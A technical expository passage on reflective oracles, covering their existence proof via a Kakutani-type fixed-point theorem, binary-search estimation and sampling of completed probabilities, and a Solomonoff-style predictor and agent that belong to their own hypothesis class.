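Separate calls to the oracle are independent, even for the same query. Suppose a variant of the liar asks the oracle the same question about itself twice, outputs 0 if both answers are 1, and outputs 1 otherwise. It outputs 1 with probability 1 − r², so r must be 1/√2, or about 0.71. If the second call always repeated the first answer, r would have to be 1/2, as for the liar. Repeated answers would also let a machine copy another machine's query and learn which random answer that machine received. With independent calls, it learns only how likely each answer was.

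### Why a reflective oracle exists

Finding a suitable answer for one machine at a time is easy, but a reflective oracle has to answer correctly about infinitely many machines at once, and each answer may affect the others. Fallenstein and colleagues use a fixed-point theorem to prove that such an oracle exists.

The hedger shows how the proof works. For each value of r, let F(r) be the set of answer probabilities that would be correct if the hedger received the answer 1 with probability r. At r = 0.5 the hedger outputs 1 with probability 0.55, so the correct answer is 1 and F(0.5) = {1}. At r = 0.6 it outputs 1 with probability 0.48, so F(0.6) = {0}. At r = 4/7 it outputs 1 with probability 1/2, and F(4/7) is the interval from 0 to 1. An acceptable oracle must answer 1 with a probability r that lies in F(r). Such an r is called a fixed point of F.

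The graph of F stays at height 1 until r = 4/7, drops vertically to 0, and stays there. The diagonal, where the height equals r, crosses the vertical segment. If F allowed only the answers 0 and 1 at r = 4/7, the graph would have a gap there, and the diagonal would pass through it without meeting the graph. For the echo, the graph stays at 0 until r = 1/2 and then rises vertically to 1, so the diagonal meets it at r = 0, 1/2 and 1.

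The full proof replaces the single number r with two infinite tables. The first lists, for each query, the probability that the oracle answers 1. The second lists each machine's distribution over output symbols. A machine partway through a computation also counts as a machine, with its input and working memory included in its description. The map F takes any pair of tables and returns all the pairs that would be correct by the following rules.

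A new answer probability must be 1 if the old output table gives the symbol a probability above p, and 0 if it gives a probability below p. If the two are equal, any answer probability is allowed. The new output distribution of a machine depends on what the machine does in its next step:

- If it performs an ordinary step of computation, it gets the distribution that the old table lists for the resulting state.
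- If it flips a coin, it gets the average of the distributions for the two resulting states.
- If it calls the oracle and the old table gives answer 1 the probability r, it gets r times the distribution for the state after answer 1, plus 1 − r times the distribution for the state after answer 0.
- If it halts with a symbol, that symbol gets probability 1. If it halts with anything else, any distribution is allowed.

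These rules look only one step ahead, so F never has to determine whether a machine halts.

The theorem is an infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which Wyeth and colleagues take from a 1952 paper by Ky Fan. It says that F has a fixed point if the set of all candidates is non-empty, convex and compact, each set F returns is non-empty, convex and closed, and the graph of F is closed. (Convex means that the set contains every weighted average of any two of its members. Closed means that it contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its members.)

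The candidates meet these conditions. A weighted average of two pairs of tables is again a pair of tables. The set of candidates is also compact, which means roughly that it is closed and no sequence in it can escape to infinity. This follows from Tychonoff's theorem, because every table entry lies in a compact set.

The sets that F returns meet them as well:

- They are non-empty because there is always a permitted entry. The only entries that could cause trouble are the output distributions, and the average of two probability distributions is again a probability distribution.
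- They are convex because each entry is either fixed by the rules or free to vary over a convex set. Averaging two permitted tables leaves the fixed entries as they were and keeps the free ones within their range.
- They are closed because a fixed entry stays the same in the limit, and the free entries vary over closed sets.

It remains to show that the graph is closed. Take a sequence of candidates that converges to a limit, and for each one choose a pair of tables that F permits, so that these pairs converge too. The limit of the chosen pairs must be permitted for the limit of the candidates. For the output distributions, one can take limits on both sides of each rule. For the answers, suppose the limiting output table gives a symbol a probability above p. Then all but finitely many tables in the sequence also give it a probability above p, so the answer probabilities are 1 from some point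 on, and so is their limit. The case below p is the same. At exactly p there is nothing to check, because every answer probability is allowed. (Testing closedness with sequences is legitimate here because there are only countably many machines and queries, a detail that a comment on *Multibit reflective oracles* points out and Wyeth and colleagues check.)

So F has a fixed point, which is a pair of tables that satisfies its own rules. The entries in its output table are the thresholds. Each machine's thresholds add up to 1 because they form a full probability distribution over symbols. They are also at least as large as the true probabilities. For every n, a machine's entry for symbol s is the probability that it outputs s within n steps, plus a nonnegative contribution from the runs that have not yet produced a symbol. The entry is therefore at least the probability of outputting s within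 n steps, for every n.

In the program that prints 1 on heads and loops on tails, the extra probability comes from the loop. The program loops in a single state, and the rule for that state requires only that its distribution equal itself, which is true of any distribution. If the table gives symbol 1 probability 0.3 in that state, the whole program's entry for symbol 1 is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65, the threshold used earlier.

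Fallenstein and colleagues prove that a reflective oracle exists for machines that output 0 or 1, and Wyeth and colleagues extend the result to any finite set of symbols. Leike and colleagues call the proof non-constructive, meaning that it doesn't show how to find such an oracle, and note that it uses the axiom of choice.

### Choosing among reflective oracles

The 2015 theorem proves slightly more than the existence of a reflective oracle. One can fix the answers to some set of queries arbitrarily and still find an oracle that satisfies the conditions on all other queries. This oracle is fully reflective if the fixed answers also satisfy the conditions and concern only machines that make no queries outside that set. The echo queries the oracle only about itself, so each of its three possible answers belongs to some fully reflective oracle.

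Machines that never halt allow even more freedom. Wyeth and colleagues point out that a machine that never calls the oracle and never outputs anything can have any completion. So for every probability distribution over infinite sequences, however far from computable, some reflective oracle lets some machine sample from it. No single oracle does this for all distributions, because there are more distributions than machines. An agent's hypothesis class therefore depends on the choice of oracle, and it can include the agent itself only if the hypotheses use the same oracle as the agent.

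### Why the answers have to be random

Because of the liar, every reflective oracle must sometimes answer randomly. The existence proof also relies on random answers, because if only 0 and 1 were allowed at the threshold, the set of permitted answers there would not be convex and Kakutani's theorem would not apply.

It also matters that a machine receives a random bit and not the probability behind it. If a machine makes at most a fixed number of calls, its output probability is a polynomial in the answer probabilities, as Fallenstein and colleagues observe. The output probability therefore changes continuously with the answer probabilities and cannot cross p without equaling p at some point. A liar that could read r could output 0 whenever r ≥ 1/2 and 1 whenever r < 1/2. Its output probability would jump from 1 to 0 without passing through 1/2, and no value of r would be correct.

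Leike and colleagues use a liar of this kind to prove that reflective oracles are not halting oracles. Suppose some machine could use any reflective oracle to determine whether ordinary programs halt. Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, and the ability to solve the halting problem is enough to compute a limit-computable function to any precision. With such an oracle, a liar could therefore compute r for its own query to within 1/3, without calling the oracle on that query, and then do the opposite. Its output would be certain, so r would have to be 0 or 1. An error of at most 1/3 is small enough to distinguish these values, so the liar would always make the oracle's answer wrong.

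This result concerns what a machine can do with every reflective oracle, but some reflective oracles reveal more. For example, an oracle could assign all the missing probability of ordinary programs to the symbol 0. A machine could then find out whether a program halts by asking about a second program that runs the first and then prints 1. At p = 1/2, the oracle would answer 1 if the first program halts and 0 if it does not. But no reflective oracle can do this for all the machines that call it. *Multibit reflective oracles* explains that a machine could ask whether it runs forever, then halt if the answer is yes and run forever if the answer is no.

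## Computing conditional probabilities of actions and percepts

A reflective oracle answers each query with one bit, but an agent needs to know the probability of each percept after an action and the probability that it will take each action next. A machine can compute these probabilities by binary search using the oracle, even when the query is about a machine that may run forever.

### Binary search

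Suppose a machine T outputs a with probability 0.3, outputs b with probability 0.5, and otherwise runs forever. The oracle's thresholds for a and b add up to 1, and neither is below T's probability of that output, so the threshold for a can be anything from 0.3 to 0.5. If it is 0.4, the threshold for b is 0.6.

A second machine can find the 0.4 by first asking whether T outputs a with probability above 1/2, and then halving the remaining interval with each new query:

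| Query | Answer | The threshold lies between |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0 | 0 and 1/2 |
| 1/4 | 1 | 1/4 and 1/2 |
| 3/8 | 1 | 3/8 and 1/2 |
| 7/16 | 0 | 3/8 and 7/16 |

Four queries leave an interval of width 1/16, and ten leave one narrower than 1/1000.

If a query hits the threshold exactly, the oracle's answer can be random. Suppose the threshold is 3/8. If the oracle answers 1 to the query at 3/8, all later queries lie above the threshold and get the answer 0, so the interval shrinks onto 3/8 from above. If it answers 0, the interval shrinks onto 3/8 from below. The search can take different paths on different runs, but its limit is always correct, as Wyeth and colleagues point out.

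The second machine never runs T but only puts T's code into its queries, so it doesn't get stuck when T does. An ordinary program can't query an oracle. It can run T on more and more sequences of coin flips and add up the probabilities of those that have produced a or b so far. The two sums approach 0.3 and 0.5, but the program can't tell whether the sequences that make up the remaining 0.2 will ever produce an output. This method gives estimates of known precision only if T is sure to halt. In that case, the sums eventually total 0.999, and from then on neither can rise by more than 0.001.

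If T itself calls the oracle, even the approximation from below may not work, because the program would need the probability of each random answer. Wyeth and colleagues therefore avoid calling T's output probabilities "lower semicomputable with oracle access", which they think could be misleading.

### Turning estimates into samples

A machine that can estimate T's completed probabilities can also produce outputs with those probabilities. Wyeth and colleagues give a procedure that needs only lower bounds, which it gets by running a binary search for each symbol. Whenever a search raises its lower bound, the procedure assigns that symbol a new piece of the interval from 0 to 1 whose length equals the increase. It also flips coins to generate the binary digits of a random number in the same interval. As soon as the digits guarantee that the number lies in an assigned piece, the procedure outputs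 that piece's symbol.

With thresholds of 0.4 for a and 0.6 for b, the first four rounds go as follows:

- In round 1, the lower bound for b rises to 1/2, so b gets the piece from 0 to 1/2. If the first flip gives the digit 0, the procedure outputs b.
- In round 2, the lower bound for a rises to 1/4, so a gets the piece from 1/2 to 3/4. The digits 1, 0 lead to the output a.
- In round 3, the lower bound for a rises to 3/8, so a gets the piece from 3/4 to 7/8. The digits 1, 1, 0 lead to the output a.
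- In round 4, the lower bound for b rises to 9/16, so b gets the piece from 7/8 to 15/16. The digits 1, 1, 1, 0 lead to the output b.

The pieces assigned to a now have a total length of 3/8, those assigned to b have a total length of 9/16, and 1/16 is unassigned. The unassigned part halves every round, so the procedure halts with probability 1, after two flips on average. The total length converges to 0.4 for a and 0.6 for b.

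The result is a new machine that is sure to halt and whose actual output probabilities are T's completed ones. Completing it again leaves these probabilities unchanged. No ordinary program can list exactly the machines that never stall, but the oracle makes this unnecessary, because one can list all machines and take the completion of each. The resulting list of hypotheses contains exactly the full probability distributions that machines sample from.

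The new machine must query the oracle about T rather than run T. A machine that runs T has the same output probabilities as T, including the missing 0.2, but the oracle may complete it differently. Wyeth and colleagues stress that the completion depends on the machine and not only on its output probabilities. Leike and colleagues write that machines that run other machines "will be completed in the same way". This is guaranteed for a machine that obtains the other's probabilities by binary search, but not for one that simulates the other step by step.

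The looser definition of a reflective oracle requires one more step because the search may end at a random point. A machine can compare a random number with the search's shrinking interval, and output 1 if the number falls below the interval and 0 if it falls above. It outputs 1 with a probability equal to the average end point. Because the machine halts with probability 1, a second binary search, with queries about this machine instead of T, always converges to that average.

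### When sampling and estimating coincide

A distribution is oracle-computable if some machine with access to the oracle samples from it. It is oracle-estimable if such a machine can compute its conditional probabilities to any chosen precision. The sampling procedure shows that every oracle-estimable distribution is oracle-computable. This includes semimeasures. If the lower bounds converged to 0.3 and 0.5, a fifth of the interval would never be assigned, so the procedure would correctly run forever with probability 0.2.

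The converse also holds for full probability distributions. If T outputs a symbol with probability 1, its thresholds equal its true probabilities, and binary search finds them.

The converse fails for semimeasures. In the example, binary search returns 0.4 and 0.6, but the true probabilities are 0.3 and 0.5. No other method can find the true probabilities of all machines either. If one could, a machine could keep estimating its own probability of outputting a, to within 1/4, and output a as soon as an estimate fell below 1/2. This leads to the same contradiction as requiring an oracle to report the true probability of a machine that repeatedly queries the oracle about itself. So a machine that reads another machine's code and runs it produces a semimeasure that is oracle-computable but not oracle-estimable.

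An agent needs to use forecasts in further computations, but because the oracle's answers can be random, repeated searches for the same threshold may give different results. If a threshold is exactly 3/8, one search may return the interval from 1/4 to 3/8, and the next the interval from 3/8 to 1/2. Both are correct, but a program designed to read from a fixed table of approximations might go wrong if the entries changed between readings. Kusum solves this by storing each approximation and returning the same one whenever the program requests it again, so the program behaves as if it had a single fixed table. Kusum concludes that if a program can compute a full probability distribution from the forecasts of an oracle-computable distribution, the new distribution is also oracle-computable.

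### One oracle for two kinds of symbol

An oracle whose thresholds add up to 1 over the actions, and separately over the percepts, is called a typed oracle. Suppose that on some history a machine outputs left with probability 0.3, right with probability 0.5 and the percept 1 with probability 0.1, and runs forever with probability 0.1. A single completion over all symbols would give a percept a probability of at least 0.1 even where an action was due. A typed oracle completes the machine twice:

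- For queries about actions, the threshold for left lies between 0.3 and 0.5, and right gets the rest.
- For queries about percepts, if the only percepts are 0 and 1, the threshold for 1 can be anything from 0.1 to 1, and 0 gets the rest.

The symbol named in the query determines which of the two distributions the oracle uses, so the same machine can serve as a policy or an environment.

Wyeth and colleagues use a single oracle for both actions and percepts. They change the fixed-point proof so that each machine's entry in the output table is a pair of distributions, one over actions and one over percepts. The set of such pairs is still convex and compact, and the rest of the proof is almost unchanged. Using two oracles would be harder because an environment may contain other agents, so it may need to query an oracle about policies, while policies query an oracle about environments. The two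 oracles would then have to give consistent answers about machines that call both. The same change to the proof also works for games in which the players have different sets of actions.

An oracle that completed only the action probabilities would be enough to list policies. But it would leave the percept probabilities incomplete in environments that stall, so a list of all machines would include some that are not proper environments.

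### Assembling a joint distribution and taking it apart

Let J be a machine that predicts whole histories, with actions and percepts completed separately. On the history left, 1, right, 0, its completed probabilities might be these:

| Next symbol | Its probability given the history before it | Probability of the history up to this point |
|---|---|---|
| left | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.36 |
| right | 0.25 | 0.09 |
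| 0 | 0.6 | 0.054 |

By the chain rule, each entry in the last column is the one above it multiplied by the new conditional probability. The factors can also be grouped by type. The action probabilities multiply to 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1, the percept probabilities multiply to 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, and the product of the two is again 0.054.

We can also recover the conditional probabilities from the last column alone by dividing each entry after the first by the one above it: 0.36/0.4 = 0.9, 0.09/0.36 = 0.25, and 0.054/0.09 = 0.6. Multiplying the two percept probabilities, 0.9 and 0.6, gives 0.54, which is the environment distribution's probability for the percepts 1, 0 when the actions are left, right.

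With the oracle, no division is needed, because the machine gives the middle column directly. Using J only on histories that end in an action yields an environment, and using it only on histories that end in a percept (or on the empty history) yields a policy. A given policy and environment can be combined by a machine that checks whether an action or a percept is due and samples from the completion of the corresponding machine. For example, replacing the policy with one that is certain to play left and then right raises the probability of the history from 0.054 to 0.54 without changing the environment. Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, calls this a "lego block" property, because the conditional probabilities combine into a joint distribution. Wyeth and Hutter describe switching between the two kinds of distribution as trivial for these machines.

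The machine contains slightly more information than its joint distribution. If J gave left probability 0, computing the conditional probability of a percept after left by division would give 0/0, but J would still have a completion on that history. Two machines with the same joint distribution can therefore predict different percepts after an action that has probability 0 under both. This cannot happen if the distribution gives every finite history positive probability.

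### What goes wrong without the oracle

Ordinary Solomonoff induction starts from the joint probabilities in the last column of the table, so it has to recover each forecast by dividing one approximation from below by another. The quotient can fall as the approximations improve. Suppose the approximations to the last two entries, 0.09 and 0.054, are currently 0.06 and 0.05. The forecast for the final percept is then 0.83. If the first approximation rises to 0.08, the forecast drops to 0.625. Multiplying probabilities avoids this problem because the product never falls when its factors grow, so a lower semicomputable policy and a lower semicomputable environment always combine into a lower semicomputable joint distribution.

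*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that M's forecasts are not lower semicomputable, using the sequence of actions on which M fails to learn the copy environment. Suppose the forecasts were lower semicomputable. Define a distribution ν over histories that takes the probability of each action from M and gives probability 1 to each percept copying the action before it. Then ν would also be lower semicomputable, so M would dominate it, and the ratio M/ν would be bounded below by a positive constant. But on histories that follow the copying rule, this ratio is the product of M's forecasts for the copied percepts, and that product goes to 0 on that sequence of actions.

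The argument uses only M's action probabilities, so it does not by itself show that the environment distribution derived from M is outside the class. Wyeth and Hutter remark that a clean example of this seems harder to find, but exchanging the roles of actions and percepts appears to give one. Let ν take its percept probabilities from M and assign probability 1 to each action after the first being a copy of the percept before it. If the derived environment distribution were lower semicomputable, ν would be too, and M would dominate it. But the harmful sequence can be constructed in the same way when the copied symbols are actions, so M/ν again goes to 0 on some history.

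One could avoid the problem by admitting only hypotheses whose conditional probabilities are lower semicomputable. These are exactly the distributions that ordinary probabilistic machines produce when they output one symbol at a time, and their conditional probabilities can be separated and recombined freely. Leike and colleagues note that they form a smaller class than the lower semicomputable joint distributions. Averaging over them requires division again, because a mixture's conditional probability is a ratio of two sums, and this may put the mixture outside the smaller class. Kusum points out that no deterministic oracle removes the mismatch either.

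With a reflective oracle, distributions like ν do belong to the class, and they become useful for proving positive results. Suppose ξ is an oracle-computable joint distribution that dominates all the others. For any oracle-computable environment μ, let ν take its percept probabilities from μ and its action probabilities from ξ. Because ν is oracle-computable, there is a constant w > 0 such that ξ ≥ w·ν on every history. The action probabilities are the same on both sides, so they cancel, leaving

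env(ξ)(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) ≥ w · μ(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ)

for every sequence of actions. This is the dominance that the ordinary joint mixture lacks, and Kusum's proof that the oracle-based predictor learns partial rules relies on comparisons of this kind. In the copy environment, the product of ξ's forecasts for the correct percepts can never fall below w, even if an adversary picks the actions.

Wyeth uses the same freedom to compare two ways of modelling an agent in its world: a dominant joint predictor, and a dominant predictor of policies combined with a separate dominant predictor of environments. Each assigns every history at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the other does, so their total logarithmic losses differ by at most a constant. Individual forecasts may still differ, especially early on, and Wyeth regards the choice between the two as essentially one of inductive bias.

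## Building a predictor that belongs to its own hypothesis class

Both results assume that some oracle-computable distribution ξ dominates all the others. Solomonoff obtained dominance by averaging over a list of hypotheses, and the completed machines provide such a list. If some machine using the same oracle can sample from this average, the average is itself on the list.

Several machines may have the same completion. One can add their weights or count each distribution only once. Kusum does the latter by having a machine search for strings to which two completions give different probabilities.

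The examples below use sequences of bits. The same construction works for histories of actions and percepts if a typed oracle completes whichever kind of symbol comes next.

### Rejection sampling

In their 2015 slides, Fallenstein and colleagues define a reflective version of Solomonoff induction. Given the history x, their predictor does the following:

1. It draws a machine at random according to the prior weights and completes it.
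2. It accepts the machine with the probability ν(x) that the completed machine gives to the history. Otherwise it goes back to step 1.
3. It runs the accepted machine on x and outputs the result.

One way to carry out step 2 is to run the completed machine on each earlier part of the history in turn and accept it only if it reproduces every symbol.

Let m(x) be the mixture Σ w(ν)·ν(x). A single round accepts ν and outputs s with probability w(ν)·ν(x)·ν(s | x) = w(ν)·ν(xs). Summing over all hypotheses gives m(xs), the probability that the round outputs s. The round accepts some hypothesis with probability m(x). Failed rounds don't affect the result, so the final output is s with probability m(xs)/m(x), which is exactly the mixture's forecast.

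For example, suppose hypothesis A outputs 1 with probability 0.9 at every step, hypothesis B outputs 1 with probability 0.5, and their weights are 2/3 and 1/3. After a single 1, a round accepts A with probability 0.6 and B with probability about 0.167. A therefore makes up 78% of acceptances, and the predictor outputs another 1 with probability 0.813, which matches Bayes' rule.

The procedure needs 1/m(x) rounds on average, which can be astronomically many after a long history. But it halts with probability 1, because one of the hypotheses is a fair coin, which gives every finite string positive probability and so keeps m(x) above 0.

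For machines that output bits, the slides also show a simpler way to sample from the completion than assigning pieces of an interval. The sampler flips a coin after each query of the binary search. On heads, it outputs the oracle's latest answer, and on tails, it continues the search. The oracle's answers are the binary digits of the threshold. The sampler outputs the first digit with probability 1/2, the second with probability 1/4, and so on, so it outputs 1 with probability equal to the threshold. For a threshold of 0.4, the digits are 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, …, and 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/64 + 1/128 + … = 0.4.

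### Weights that sum to less than 1

Rejection sampling works if a program can draw a machine according to the prior weights. This is possible, for example, if the i-th machine has weight 1/(i(i + 1)), because these weights sum to 1. A comment on *Single-bit reflective oracles are enough* points out that the method does not extend to the usual weights, 2^(−K). A program can only approach these from below, and they sum to less than 1.

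The usual weights are useful because, up to a constant factor, they are at least as large as any others that a program can approximate from below. For example, machine number 2^1000 has a weight of about 2^(−2000) under the first scheme, but its weight under the second might be 2^(−30) because "2^1000" is a short description. The ln(1/w) bound on the predictor's total error would then drop from about 1,386 to 21.

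Suppose A has weight 0.6 and B has weight 0.3, and in each round of rejection sampling the draw runs forever with the remaining probability of 0.1. After a single 1, a round accepts a machine with probability 0.69, so the predictor eventually outputs something with probability 0.69/(0.69 + 0.1), or 87%. After a hundred 1s, a round accepts a machine with probability of only about 0.000016, so the predictor almost certainly gets stuck first. The oracle then determines nearly the whole forecast, and its definition allows it to favour 0, however strongly the history supports A.

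In this example, one could rescale the weights to 2/3 and 1/3. But a program can approximate the sum of the usual weights only from below, so if it divides by its current estimate, it may later have to lower the rescaled weights. Wyeth and colleagues note that the rescaled mixture is not even lower semicomputable.

### A machine that divides by its own probability of the past

A machine with the oracle can approach m(xs) from below by including more hypotheses and improving its estimates of their weights. Dividing by m(x) would bring back the ratio problem. Wyeth and colleagues avoid this by dividing instead by the machine's own completed probability of the history, which the machine can compute to any precision.

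Call the machine Q and its completion ξ. Given the history x, Q does the following:

1. It obtains its own code.
2. It computes ξ(x) by asking the oracle about Q at each earlier point in the history and multiplying the completed probabilities.
3. For each symbol s, it approaches m(xs)/ξ(x) from below.
4. It uses these lower bounds in the sampling procedure from the previous section, which outputs s with probability m(xs)/ξ(x).

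Leike and colleagues had already divided by the completed mixture in 2016. They argued that this is not circular because the denominator concerns only the shorter history. The numerator, however, is self-referential. Because ξ is one of the hypotheses in the mixture, Q has to query the oracle about Q itself on the current history. This is possible because Q never runs itself, and a reflective oracle answers such queries consistently.

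The proof that ξ dominates every hypothesis ν takes five steps. Here Q(s | x) is the probability that Q outputs s before completion.

| Step | Reason |
|---|---|
| ξ(xs) = ξ(x) · ξ(s \| x) | Chain rule |
| ≥ ξ(x) · Q(s \| x) | Completion never lowers an output probability |
| = ξ(x) · m(xs)/ξ(x) | Construction of Q |
| = m(xs) | ξ(x) cancels |
| ≥ w(ν) · ν(xs) | The sum m(xs) includes this term, and no term is negative |

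The third step requires m(xs)/ξ(x) to be a possible output probability, so ξ(x) must not be 0 and the ratios for the different symbols must add up to at most 1. Both conditions follow from ξ(x) ≥ m(x), which we prove by induction on the length of the history. For the empty history, ξ is 1 and m is the sum of the weights, which is at most 1. Now suppose ξ(x) ≥ m(x) for some history x. Then ξ(x) is positive. The hypotheses are full probability distributions, so the values m(xs) add up to m(x), and the output probabilities add up to m(x)/ξ(x), which is at most 1. The five steps then show that ξ(xs) ≥ m(xs), which completes the induction.

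Since ξ is the completion of a machine, it is one of the hypotheses it dominates. Its forecasts, unlike M's, are no harder to compute than those of the hypotheses, so other machines in the class can use them.

Wyeth applies this predictor to histories of actions and percepts. If the agent's policy and its environment are both oracle-computable, the distribution over histories they produce together is too. The learning problem is then realizable, and the ln(1/w) bound applies to the agent's forecasts of both its own actions and its percepts.

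### A worked example

Suppose A and B, again with weights 0.6 and 0.3, are the only hypotheses. At the first step, Q outputs 1 with probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.69 and 0 with probability 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.21. With probability 0.1, it never outputs anything. If the oracle splits this 0.1 evenly between the two outputs, ξ assigns probability 0.74 to 1 and 0.26 to 0.

After a 1, Q divides m(11) = 0.6 × 0.81 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.561 by 0.74. The table shows the result, along with the other cases:

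| History | Q outputs 1 | Q outputs 0 | Q never outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.758 | 0.174 | 0.068 |
| 0 | 0.496 | 0.312 | 0.192 |

However the oracle fills the gap after the 1, it cannot lower the 0.758. The completed probability of the string 11 is therefore at least 0.74 × 0.758 = 0.561, which is the probability the mixture assigns to it.

The first completion raised the probability of 1 above the mixture's 0.69, so Q divides by a larger number at the next step. Q's output probabilities are therefore lower than the mixture's forecasts of 0.813 for another 1 and 0.187 for a 0. This reduction exactly offsets the earlier increase, which is why ξ(x) cancels in the proof.

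Wyeth and colleagues compare this repeated completion to Solomonoff's normalisation, but note that it may not preserve the ratios between forecasts. Here Q is 3.3 times as likely to output 1 as 0 at the first step, but after completion the ratio falls to 2.8.

We can also treat the gap as an extra hypothesis determined by the oracle. Because ξ is never below m, and both split the probability of each string fully between its two continuations, their difference behaves like a distribution with weight 0.1. If the oracle splits every gap evenly, this extra hypothesis is a fair coin, and ξ is the ordinary Bayesian mixture of A, B and the coin with weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With another oracle, the extra hypothesis could be badly wrong, but A and B would keep their weights and the resulting guarantees.

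The construction completes the forecasts but not the weights. That is enough for prediction, but not for Thompson sampling, in which an agent chooses a single hypothesis at random and acts on it for a while. Thompson sampling requires completed weights that sum to 1, and Wyeth and colleagues do not know whether the weights would still sum to 1 if the oracle completed them one at a time.

### Hypotheses built from the predictor's own forecasts

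Since machines can compute ξ's forecasts, a hypothesis can use those forecasts and change some of them. A program that turns ξ's forecasts into those of a hypothesis ν only has to describe the changes. Kusum proves that if this program is k bits long, then ξ's total logarithmic loss exceeds ν's by at most k + C bits on every sequence, where C is a constant.

Suppose a deterministic rule fixes some of the bits, such as "every second bit repeats the one before it". A hypothesis that follows the rule where it applies and copies ξ's predictions everywhere else has no loss on the fixed bits. ξ's total loss on those bits is therefore at most k + C bits, however the other bits are produced. By comparison, Bauwens and Kuznetsov's bound for the normalised ordinary predictor is exponential in the length of the program.

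A rule can also give only a range, such as a probability between 0.6 and 0.8 that a 1 follows another 1. Kusum's comparison hypothesis moves any forecast by ξ that lies outside this range to the nearest end, so 0.5 becomes 0.6, 0.9 becomes 0.8, and 0.7 stays the same. If the true probabilities always lie in the range, these changes never make the forecast worse on average, and the comparison limits how often ξ's forecasts can be far outside it. If k + C is 100, the expected number of forecasts in an infinite sequence that are more than 0.1 outside the range is at most 3,466.

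The same method shows that ξ is calibrated on every sequence, including those that no machine could produce. Suppose ξ repeatedly gave 1 a probability of 0.65, but 80% of the bits it forecast this way were 1s. A hypothesis that replaced 0.65 with 0.8 would gain about 0.078 bits on each such forecast. If describing that hypothesis took 50 bits (including C), its advantage would exceed the bound after about 640 of these forecasts, which is impossible. By Kusum's theorem, if ξ's forecasts fall within a given range often enough, the frequency of 1s after those forecasts eventually comes arbitrarily close to that range. Forecasts near the ends of the range count for less, because a machine cannot always tell which side of a boundary a number is on.

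### An environment that contradicts the predictor

Fallenstein and colleagues test their predictor on an environment that outputs whichever bit the predictor considers less likely. They remark that one could do this to a real-world predictor too. With a reflective oracle, this spoiler is an ordinary member of the predictor's own class, because a machine can query the oracle on whether Q's next output is 1 with probability above 1/2 and output the opposite of the answer.

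Let f be the probability that ξ assigns to the next bit being 1. The environment always outputs 0 if f is above 1/2 and 1 if f is below 1/2. If f is exactly 1/2, the oracle may answer randomly, so the environment's output may also be random.

Suppose the predictor has only two hypotheses, A with weight 0.75 and this contrarian environment with weight 0.25. At the first step, A alone contributes 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675 to f, which is already above 1/2, so the environment outputs 0. The contrarian hypothesis assigned this output probability 1 and A assigned it only 0.1, so the contrarian's weight rises to 0.25/0.325, or about 0.769.

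At the second step, A contributes only 0.208 to f. If f were above 1/2, the contrarian would be certain to output 0, and f would be just 0.208. If f were below 1/2, the contrarian would be certain to output 1, and f would be 0.977. Both cases are contradictory, so f must be exactly 1/2. This requires the contrarian to output 1 with probability (0.5 − 0.208)/0.769 = 0.38, so the oracle must answer 1 with probability 0.62. If the second bit is also 0, the third step follows in the same way:

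| Step | Contrarian's weight | Probability that it outputs 1 | Forecast f |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.675 |
| 2 | 0.769 | 0.38 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.954 | 0.481 | 0.5 |

The ln(1/w) bound shows that the full predictor also settles at 1/2. Whenever f is not exactly 1/2, the environment is certain to output the bit to which ξ gave a probability below 1/2, which adds more than ln 2 to the total relative entropy. If the environment's weight is 2^(−20), the total is at most 20 × ln 2, so the expected number of these steps is below 20. With probability 1, the forecast is therefore exactly 1/2 from some point on. The environment's true probability of outputting 1 also converges to 1/2, because any lasting difference would keep adding to the total.

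A contrarian that always output 0 when f was exactly 1/2 would make the predictor's total error grow without limit, so the bound implies that no machine with the oracle can implement such a contrarian.

The predictor still loses about one bit per step against the contrarian, as it would against a fair coin. But even the hypothesis that describes the environment exactly gives each bit a probability close to 1/2, and its expected total loss is at most 20 bits lower than the predictor's.

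## Choosing actions without leaving the hypothesis class

An agent has to turn its forecasts into actions. If no machine with the oracle could do this, the agent's policy would be outside its hypothesis class, as AIXI's is, even though its predictor is inside.

The value of an action is the discounted reward that the agent expects after taking it. Suppose that these values lie between 0 and 1, and that a machine with the oracle can compute them to any precision. The method below works whether the agent calculates them by planning its later actions or by predicting them.

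For a fixed number of steps ahead, a machine can compute the value from the agent's forecasts by adding, multiplying and, if the agent plans, taking maxima. It can ignore the distant future because rewards lie between 0 and 1 and later rewards count for less. If each reward counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, all rewards after the next 44 steps carry less than 1% of the total weight. Wyeth and colleagues assume that a machine can compute the sum of all remaining discount weights to any precision. If it could compute only the individual weights, it could approximate their sum only from below, and so could not determine how many steps were enough.

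### Why estimates are not enough

A machine can find the action with the larger value by narrowing down both values until their ranges no longer overlap, but only if the values differ. If the values are 0.6 and 0.601, eleven halvings are enough. If both are exactly 0.6, the ranges always overlap and the machine runs forever.

A tie doesn't prevent us from estimating the values. If two numbers are both within 0.001 of 0.6, so is the larger of them. But the estimates never show which action has the larger value, or that the two values are equal.

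Stopping at a fixed precision and picking the action that looks better guarantees only that the action is nearly the best, as with the relaxed version of AIXI. Leike and Hutter proved that exact AIXI, unlike the relaxed version, is not limit-computable.

An environment that predicts the agent can force exact ties between actions. Suppose that, on the agent's last step, the environment samples an action from the agent's own policy and gives reward 1 if the agent does something else. If the policy plays action 1 with probability r, action 1 has value 1 − r and action 0 has value r. An optimal policy would never play action 1 if r were above 1/2, and would always play it if r were below 1/2. The agent's policy can therefore be optimal only if r is exactly 1/2, which makes the two values equal.

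### Letting the oracle decide

Fallenstein and colleagues solve the problem with one call to the oracle. They build a machine E that outputs 1 with probability

(value of action 1 − value of action 0 + 1) / 2.

The difference between the values lies between −1 and 1, so this is always a valid probability. It is above 1/2 if action 1 is better, below 1/2 if action 0 is better, and 1/2 if they tie. The agent asks the oracle whether E outputs 1 with probability above 1/2 and takes the oracle's answer as its action.

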